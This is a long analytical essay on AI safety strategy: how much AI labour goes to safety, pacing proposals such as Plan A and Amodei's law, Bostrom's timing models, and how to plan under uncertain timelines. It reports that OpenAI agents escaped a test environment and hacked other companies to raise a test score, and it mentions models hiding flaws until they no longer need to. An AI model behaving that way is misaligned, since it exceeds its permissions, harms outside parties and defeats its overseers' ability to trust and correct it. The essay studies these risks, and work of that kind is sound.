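If 0.1% of the labour in the window goes to safety, it adds only 2% to the safety work people had already done, while 999 times as much labour goes to other things, mostly making AI more capable. At 10%, the total amount of safety work triples. At 50%, it grows elevenfold. If the other half goes to capability research, that research gets half the labour it could have had, so a large safety share can also lengthen the window.

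In practice the workforce would probably grow during the year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year. If the workforce grew at that rate, every figure for new work would be about seven and a half times as large. Only about 5% of the year's labour would fall in the first three months, so starting three months late would lose little of the total effort. But it would also lose a quarter of the time, which matters for research in which each step depends on the last.

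The share of computing power Anthropic recently gave to safety looks better than Cotra's example. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week at one company, and it measures computing power, most of which did not go to AI-driven research. But if 6% of AI labour also went to safety, that would be 60 times the share Cotra fears.

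The share could still fall quickly if companies added new labour only to capability research, so a company could reach Cotra's bad outcome without cutting its safety team. If safety work stayed the same size while total AI labour grew 25-fold a year, its share would fall from 6% to 0.1% in about 15 months.

Stopping one dangerous project is not enough to redirect labour to safety, because researchers will find other uses for the chips. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the amount used for reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concludes that computing power is flexible and that discussions about slowing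 AI should consider where it will go.

### Could someone make them do it?

Companies could agree to spend the same share of their resources on safety, so that none of them fell behind. Cotra thinks such an agreement would probably run into serious antitrust problems, although a government could help coordinate it. A law could instead require half of all computing power to go to safety, but someone would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was doing. She doubts that regulators currently have the technical expertise to do this.

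There are two proposals for making this more practical. In one, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log everything they run on their chips and publish how they divide their computing power. They also propose a way to separate capability research from other research, and estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, auditors could easily check a company's promise to use half its computing power for safety, but they might not be able to tell whether it was using 0.1% or 5%.

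The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. After a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work. This might slow dangerous research, but the proposal accepts new AI applications and more service for customers as uses for those resources, so a company could comply without doing any more protective work.

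A company could get computing power for safety research by serving its customers less instead of cutting capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice. Taking the computing power from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, so the company doesn't fall behind technically. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, devoting a lot of computing power to safety early in the period cuts it to 51% in the main version of the model. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

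The exact percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet, but the model challenges the idea that competition makes redirection impossible. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability. That exception may be important because Pachocki says OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI overall. A company could therefore meet a safety target partly with work that also makes its models more powerful.

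Even a company that wanted to keep its promise could be too slow. Cotra says large corporations find it very hard to change abruptly. She would like them to steadily raise the share of AI labour that goes to safety as AI improves, so that they never need a huge jump. She would also like companies to report honestly how they divide their staff, internal use of AI and training effort between safety and capabilities. A company that already devoted 20% of its effort to safety when the window opened would have shown that it could manage a large programme, whereas one at 1% would have to create such a programme during an unusually busy time.

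### Buying AI labour from outside

Charitable funders could pay for protective work that companies neglect. Cotra thinks AI labour may replace salaries as funders' main expense, and suggests preparing in stages. Funders and grantees would keep testing which parts of their work AI can do, and funders would track their AI spending separately. A funder that expects the window in six years could then check whether that spending is growing fast enough. It could also move money towards whatever AI does well. If AI turned out to be excellent at mathematics, more mathematical approaches to safety might become the best ones to fund.

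The leading laboratories already spend on this scale. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days that comes to more than $150,000, about as much as another salary. The heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million a year. A safety organisation that budgets only for salaries and a few chatbot subscriptions can't work this way.

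AI labour is already cheap for some tasks. Anthropic's nine agents used about $18,000 of computing power in their 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, a billion dollars would buy over 44 million hours, the equivalent of more than 22,000 people working full time for a year. Few funders have enough well-defined problems for a workforce of that size, so most would need to start writing them before the window opened.

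Funders may also find it hard to act in time. Cotra said that at Open Philanthropy, a junior staff member usually proposed a grant and two to four layers of managers then had to agree. She thought a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour would need a different process. Wiblin imagined himself hesitating for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing left.

This decision would be easier if AI had already transformed the foundation. Its AI team might then have the equivalent of 1,000 members instead of 45, and everyone would know from experience how useful AI was. Cotra worries more about a foundation where AI still makes terrible mistakes in grantmaking but has become superb at technical safety research. Its staff should already be spending heavily, but they might not feel that it was time to do so.

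Outsiders also need a company willing to sell them AI labour. A company that was far ahead might keep its best models for itself, or it might charge enormous prices because chips used to serve customers couldn't be used to build a more powerful model. Cotra expects the early part of the window to be fairly open, with the leading companies within about a month of each other and investors demanding revenue. Later, an intelligence explosion could widen the gaps between companies. If progress speeds up as AI improves, a company with a small lead reaches the faster stage first and pulls further ahead.

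A funder can partly protect itself against high prices by investing in companies that make chips, or by owning chips and renting them out until the window opens. If the price of AI labour rose fivefold, a foundation with $1 billion in cash could buy only a fifth of what it could have bought before. If it had put half the money in chip companies whose shares also rose fivefold, it would have $3 billion and could buy three fifths of what it could have bought before. Neither shares nor chips would help if the leading company refused to sell access to its models, so Cotra says funders might also have to negotiate that access.

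### Preparing people for the last years

If most alignment research will happen in the last few years before superintelligence, people can help by preparing whoever will do it. Eli Tyre argued this in 2021, calling the last few months to years "final crunch time". Many people were saying that alignment research at the time was valuable mainly because it would enable later, more critical research. Tyre replied that research progress was only one way to help with that later research.

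Tyre thought researchers would need access to the most advanced AI systems, and positions from which their findings could influence how companies deployed those systems. He thought they should learn the relevant fields beforehand, because there would be no time to study later. They should also practise picking up new tools quickly, since he expected useful ones to appear perhaps every month. He suggested spending a week or a month each year working as productively as possible regardless of cost, to find out which expensive help was worth paying for. He also wanted people to learn how much rest they needed to do their best work, because they would be tempted to exhaust themselves when the stakes were highest.

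Tyre's prediction about the work itself has held up well. In 2021 much alignment research was abstract, partly because researchers had no powerful systems to experiment on, and he expected far more practical testing later. Chen and colleagues' experiment is an example of such testing, except that AI agents now do much of it themselves. Researchers preparing today would therefore need to practise choosing problems for many agents at once and judging the results, which few people could have done in 2021.

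One of Tyre's readers suggested fire drills, in which a team spends a day or a week pretending that a company has just announced a breakthrough. Another suggested keeping a list of people who work on other things but would join the effort in an emergency. A third asked who would decide that the emergency had begun, and warned that people could waste much of the available time arguing about it. A drill would be an easy way to find out whether an organisation had an answer.

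People who don't do research will also have to make good decisions quickly. Forethought has sketched AI tools that could help them understand their situation, and two of these would be especially useful in the window. One would let anyone ask a question about the future and get an estimate as good as a superforecaster's. The other would give everyone professional-grade political analysis based on public information, so that people could see when politicians or companies are acting in their own interest. It might help the public notice someone using the emergency to gain power.

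The forecasting tool would need to be better than superforecasters on questions about AI itself, because they underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did in Todd's comparison. A tool that only matched them might lead a government to think it had more time than it did. It could still be very useful for more familiar questions, such as how a rival state would respond to a proposed treaty.

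Many British civil servants are trained to think about possible futures. The reader who defended scenario planning as an exercise also worried that their departments might stop paying for this training once a computer could do the job. Officials might then consider only the four options on the screen and miss ones that people with local knowledge would have suggested. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping the training and having officials work out their own options before they consult the tool.

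## Can the window be made longer?

Cotra and many others think that about twelve months between automated AI R&D and superintelligence would be too short, and want to slow AI down. They disagree about when the slowdown should start, how long it should last and who should be able to impose it.

### Slowing down early or late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the real system and raise its abilities gradually while looking for failures. In his scenario, progress is very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for about a year. It then slows to roughly its pace before AGI, and after several more years it becomes very slow.

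Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and safety work cuts it by a tenth every year before AGI but by a tenth every month just afterwards. A three-month pause before AGI would lower the risk to 19.5%. The same pause just after AGI would lower it to 14.6%, a reduction about ten times as large.

Pausing early can also make it harder to pause later. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support another when it would help. A company three months ahead of its competitors can pause for three months before they catch up, but if it does so this year, it may have no lead left when AGI arrives. And if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends.

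Early delay still helps slow preparations such as building factories, which gain as much from an extra month in 2026 as from one in 2028. Late pauses also need early preparation. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), says the technology for countries to monitor each other's data centres would take one or two years to get ready.

### Bostrom's case for going fast and then pausing

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His model counts only the interests of people alive today, who have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives people longer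 lives on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that everyone dies. This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

A more realistic version lets people wait while safety improves. If *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), the delay that gives the longest expected life is

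*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the answer is negative, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

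Long delays are best only when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting usually achieves too little. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk reaches about 19%. Another year of safety work would then save about 2% of people, but roughly as many would die of other causes during that year.

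The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that one in 40 people, or 2.5%, die in the first year. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population. The rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, but it would stay well below 2.5% for the next few years. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, using the real death rate would lengthen the best delay from eight months to several years.

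Bostrom extends the basic model and finds that people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that they would lose a lot by waiting for it. People who dislike gambling with their lives should also wait longer. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch.

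When he includes the burst of safety progress after AGI, the best plan is often to pause at that point for some months or a few years. In some versions, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than the default, so that the fast safety progress starts earlier.

In his last model, people use safety tests to decide how long the pause should be. A system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. If the risk stayed the same between tests, the safer system would pass three in a row 73% of the time and the riskier one 51% of the time. Three passes would therefore barely distinguish them, but a system with a 95% chance of causing catastrophe would almost never pass all three. So the tests are useful mainly for catching very dangerous systems, and only if decision-makers are willing to wait when a system fails.

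### What if future people count?

The answer depends heavily on whether people not yet born are counted. Suppose someone cares only about humanity's survival, and dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year until superintelligence removes them. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under the same formula is about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is just under 1% instead of 19%. Ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, because other people will be born.

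*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reached a less cautious result. It found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, which is worrying if such people run the companies.

Bostrom doesn't claim to have found the best date all things considered. In the online version of the paper, he says he planned to analyse existential risk too but left it out because of length. In 2003 he had argued that very long delays could be best if they made humanity more likely to survive. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the new paper an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Many people alive today also want humanity to continue after they die, and the total of their remaining years doesn't measure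 this.

The advice to go fast also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom likes the idea of the leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because that needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he saw companies leading by only a few months, and much of the burst of safety progress he describes would take about a year. A government could impose a longer pause, though he worries that it might exempt the military or never end the pause. An international ban with strict inspections could prevent secret military projects, but he thinks it is the most likely of the three to become permanent. If none of these options is available when AGI arrives, people who hurried to get there will have given up time without getting a pause in return.

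### Moving up slowly

Cotra would spread the slowdown over the whole transition. She told 80,000 Hours that if there were a clear warning that a twelve-month transition was about to begin, she would vote to make it last ten or twenty years. She doesn't want to stop for ten years and then start again, because people would have no chance to learn from slightly stronger systems before much stronger ones arrived.

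She expects that, by default, nearly all AI labour will go into making more and better AI. A complete pause would reduce that share to zero, but companies could also choose any share in between and use the rest of the labour for protective work. She thinks it might even be worth making AI somewhat more capable during this period, if developers concentrated on abilities such as biodefence and the systems remained controllable. She imagines many small pauses and changes of direction.

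People who disagree about whether to slow AI down may want it to move at similar speeds. Cotra says that accelerationists often expect the benefits of AI to take 50 or 100 years to spread and want to cut this to 35 years, while people who fear catastrophe expect a transition of about a year and want to stretch it to ten years. A rule that slowed AI research only when measurements showed a sudden acceleration would do little to delay those benefits if the accelerationists' forecast was right.

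### Plan A

In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues described a slower path in detail in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They call it Plan A because they recommend it, but they do not predict that it will happen. In their scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the United States and China kept racing, but the two governments agree to slow down and it arrives in 2040.

The agreement begins with chips, because only a few companies can design or make the ones that advanced AI needs. The two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to check that they did. The governments would find existing chips by looking for very large data centres and following sales records. According to Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, the AI Futures Project thinks these methods could locate 98.5% of existing chips.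 All these chips would go into data centres that both countries could monitor and inspect.

The two governments would then ban intelligence explosions and set a limit on AI's abilities, which they would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at roughly the level of the best human experts. Enormous numbers of AI systems at that level would work on alignment in guarded data centres, while AI from other companies and countries monitored them. If the systems couldn't solve alignment, the pause could continue indefinitely.

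In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo explains why the plan would also require companies to publish their research methods. Outsiders could then spot unsafe practices and hidden biases, and other companies and countries could catch up, so no single group would control the strongest AI. Conversations with customers would stay private.

The plan also covers what would happen if the agreement collapsed. By then the world would have ten or 100 times as much computing power, so a new race would go faster than the one the agreement had stopped. The plan would therefore let each country destroy data centres that the other had built since the agreement. They could install switches for disabling each other's chips, or build the new centres in third countries. For example, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the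 other side could destroy the buildings without killing anyone or starting a world war.

Alexander gives several reasons not to delay much beyond 2040. Arms agreements often fail within decades. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might eventually use them to start its own intelligence explosion, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms could also let someone train dangerous AI on a few ordinary research computers, which no inspector could find.

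This is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. The economy would double about once a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs. The governments would limit growth in both countries so that neither pulled far ahead, and would pay citizens a share of the proceeds.

Plan A requires a lot from both governments. They would have to agree on the deal, control the chip supply and let a rival inspect their most valuable facilities. They would also have to keep raising the limit together and accept that the rival could destroy much of their computing power. The monitoring hardware would be cheap, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares the relationship to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Officials on both sides would talk constantly and plan together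 while spying on each other.

The plan's creators put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does. If the chance of catastrophe without the plan is 60%, which fits his view that losing control is more likely than not in a race, the plan would lower the risk by 45 percentage points if governments adopted it. But with a 5% to 20% chance of adoption, it lowers the overall risk by only about two to nine points. Most of its potential value therefore depends on making governments more likely to adopt it.

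Hidden projects are one of the largest uncertainties. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of its creators had different intuitions about such projects, and that they could improve their analysis considerably with more work. One commenter on the plan objected to publishing research, because researchers might discover and share a method efficient enough for superintelligence to run on modest hardware. The commenter would restrict sharing and keep Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories at all times. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method and could each run it in secret. Kokotajlo says that such restrictions have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

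Someone who worked on Plan A prefers to rely mainly on severe limits on chip supply while letting algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Plan A also includes a more drastic alternative, Plan S, which would halt development for longer. Kokotajlo considers Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better.

Kokotajlo and Bostrom differ most about how long safety research needs. Bostrom assumes a burst of progress, without experimental evidence. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too little, because an intelligent system could hide its flaws until it no longer had to, and researchers might need to stop and retrain several times. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve alignment in a few years. A 90-day pause might be enough to fix known faults, but it would be far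 too short to solve alignment.

### The proposals of late 2026

Governments and companies took up the idea of slowing AI down after OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said companies might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare.

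A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter gains no time by itself, but it could make a later slowdown possible.

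The US government could already delay the release of particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of one of its own. These measures can keep a model from customers, but the company may still be able to use it to build the next one.

In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI, with independent checks. The letter says the laboratories should cooperate until progress on safety has clearly overtaken the race for capability. It calls on them to act themselves because AI may move faster than governments can, but it also calls for government action.

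Amodei, who opposes a general pause, has a more specific proposal. In June he called for mandatory tests of models for dangers including loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

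The wait directly targets the cycle that drives an intelligence explosion. If a 12-month transition involved four such models, the waits would lengthen it by 8 to 12 months, to a total of 20 to 24. That could nearly double the time available, but it is far less than the 10 or 20 years Cotra wants. The law would also need to base each wait on progress since the last one, or a company could release a series of slightly stronger models and never have to stop.

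On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Pachocki suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower score is better, so each limit would be a score that models may not go below without further safeguards.

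Four days later, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Its use would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its text prediction. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity although only one could run a research project. This is a serious problem for the proposed measure, but laboratories could keep the same system of limits and use a better measure, such as the share of AI research that AI leads.

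| Proposal | What starts a delay | Who enforces it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | An agreement between the US and China | Both governments, with inspections | About ten years, or more if alignment is unsolved |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet; it asks for the tools | Nobody yet | None by itself |
| New York letter | An agreement among laboratories | The laboratories, with independent checks | As long as safety lags behind |
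| Amodei's law | A much stronger model is ready to help build the next | The US government | 60 to 90 days each time, more if it blocks training |
| OpenAI's limits | A model reaches a limit without adequate safeguards | Laboratories that agree to the limits | However long the safeguards take |

### Is it regulatory capture, or too little?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it covers instead of the public. Some suspicion is reasonable, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. A company with billions in revenue can afford outside tests and resident evaluators much more easily than a new competitor. If every company has to wait 90 days at the same point, a company with a one-month lead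 also keeps it.

But a rule can help the leading companies and still make AI safer. Congress could reduce that advantage by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier and by letting an independent body set the tests. Sacks's charge is therefore a stronger objection to how a rule is written than to slowing AI down.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think these plans don't go nearly far enough. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and again demanded a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

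A ban could gain far more time than a 90-day wait. Regulators wouldn't have to judge whether each new safeguard was good enough, but they would still have to decide which systems the ban covered. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, 2026) objects that the bill's definitions would include systems people already use. On Bostrom's assumptions, a permanent ban would also deprive everyone alive today of the chance of a much longer life.

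In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Plan A would also prohibit such rapid progress, but with China's agreement. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and at most 20% for research. He expects that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers, because they rely heavily on American advances.

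## How should effort be divided when nobody knows the date?

The possibility of a slowdown makes the date of advanced AI even harder to predict. If governments adopted something like Plan A, superintelligence might come around 2040, but some forecasters expect AI to take over its own development in 2027 if there is no slowdown. People choosing a career or making a grant have to decide without knowing which will happen.

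### How far apart are the estimates?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports some of the latest forecasts for AGI. In April and May, the institute asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

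The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, their answers imply that AGI doesn't become more likely than not until the late 2050s.

The milestone is so demanding that the world could change completely before AI reaches it. An AI system could do nearly all AI research and still fall short because it was a mediocre negotiator. The same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the invention of agriculture. Todd found that AI experts' short-range forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress.

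People at AI companies give much earlier dates. According to Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought), Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people would almost certainly exist by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers expected the same of their own jobs.

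Company staff have an interest in believing in their own product, but some outsiders now give similar dates. In November 2026, after METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their models had put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR found by November at less than 4%.

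Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than double the research labour. AI improves through larger training runs and better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, improving methods two to three times as fast with no extra computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining that pace takes still more, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers are working as if they were ten times as fast. If the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

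But the doubling is uncertain. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the figure were 1.3, AI would be helping researchers far less, and the case for a takeoff in 2027 would be much weaker.

Individual forecasters also change their minds a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from about 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year, and 2027 by the end of 2022. The milestones weren't exactly the same, and the first two dates are reconstructions. By early 2026, his median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work was back at 2030. Someone planning around his median would have expected to have about 50 years in 2018, but only about 10 by late 2020.

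More debate among experts would remove only part of this uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and individual experts' own uncertainty for the rest.

### Where does an hour or a dollar do the most good?

Planners need to estimate how likely each date is and how much good the work would do if AI arrived then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second quantity leverage and compares it across three dates for automated AI R&D.

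- **By the end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. Takeoff is fast because it comes mainly from better software. Most governments and industries still use little AI, and no binding international agreement exists. The AI safety community is fairly rich from its shares in AI companies but can't spend most of the money in time.
- **By the end of 2035.** An American project probably leads, but China has a substantial chance. Society has had about ten years to get used to AI at today's level, and takeoff is probably slower.
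- **By the end of 2045.** China and the United States are equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower still, so people may be able to use a great deal of human-level AI labour while it happens.

The value of preventing a takeover depends on how good the future would be without one, as in MacAskill's two-factor formula. Forethought estimates that this future would be worth 30–50% more if takeoff comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045.

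The early date does worse mainly because a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power before anyone can respond. Takeoff is likely to be slower on later dates partly because of the order in which AI takes over different kinds of work. Software research can speed up quickly and will probably be automated first, while designing chips and building the factories to make them take longer. Later dates are also more likely if AI is hard to improve, which would slow takeoff too. A slower takeoff gives governments more warning and more help from AI.

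The late date does worse mainly because authoritarian states, especially China, are likely to have more influence by then. China may have built its own chip industry, and it may be better than the United States at expanding production quickly. The world would also spend more years exposed to AI-designed pandemics and great-power war before superintelligence could help prevent them.

### How much do these numbers rest on judgement?

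They rest almost entirely on judgement. In the note's appendix, Mia and Will separately estimate the value of a future without AI takeover by multiplying four probabilities, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best achievable future.

| Chance that, without AI takeover | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
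| The world avoids other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, which would make the middle date worth about 75% more than the late one on her estimates, instead of 93%.

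She quantifies these reasons in her first row. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive lead over everyone else, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with a 50% risk that a tiny group would then control nearly everything. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. For 2035 the American coup risk falls to 10%, but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 30%. These changes nearly cancel, leaving a total risk of about 21%.

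The result depends heavily on her view of China. If a Chinese lead carried only a 20% risk of such extreme concentration, the chance of avoiding it would be about 79% in 2027, 89% in 2035 and 88% in 2045. On this measure, 2045 would then do about as well as 2035, although her other estimates would still favour 2035.

Forethought names concentrated power as the main problem with the early date, but the first row explains only a small part of the difference. Moving from 2027 to 2035 improves that row by 5% in Mia's estimates and 8% in Will's. Most of the gain comes from the last two rows, partly because they include less extreme cases, such as 100 people sharing control. These are also the hardest probabilities to estimate. Mia describes some of her numbers as "illegible guesses", and Will says he is particularly unsure about the last row. Their estimates of the future's overall value differ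 about fivefold for the early date.

Both initially expected a later date to be better and changed their minds partly because of China. They say a slightly different model, or doing the exercise on another day, could easily have put the early date first. The percentages are therefore weak evidence for favouring 2035. The method is more useful, because it shows that a higher risk of takeover isn't enough to make an early date the best one to work on.

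### Why researchers and funders should differ

By Forethought's figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point if takeoff comes in 2035 does as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points if takeoff comes in 2027. Experienced researchers and policymakers may well be able to achieve that larger reduction if takeoff comes early, because few other people are ready to help. Money is harder to use quickly, because a foundation with tens of billions of dollars can't create good organisations and train their staff within a year or two. It could do so over nine years, and a slower takeoff might also let it buy a lot of AI labour.

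Forethought therefore concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if automated AI R&D arrives in two to ten years, and that researchers should focus on the early part of that range and funders on the later part. The remaining risk is probably also lower if automation arrives later, because others will have had longer to reduce it.

Work to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over probably has the most leverage if takeoff is more than ten years away. This work has no effect if AI does take over, and Forethought expects that to be less likely if takeoff comes later. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% if takeoff is early and 80% if it is late. The same improvement in how countries share power is then worth a third more if takeoff is late. Forethought is less sure whether people could make an equally large improvement later. They would understand the problem better,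 but they might have lost their current contacts in the leading AI companies, or a government might have taken control of AI development.

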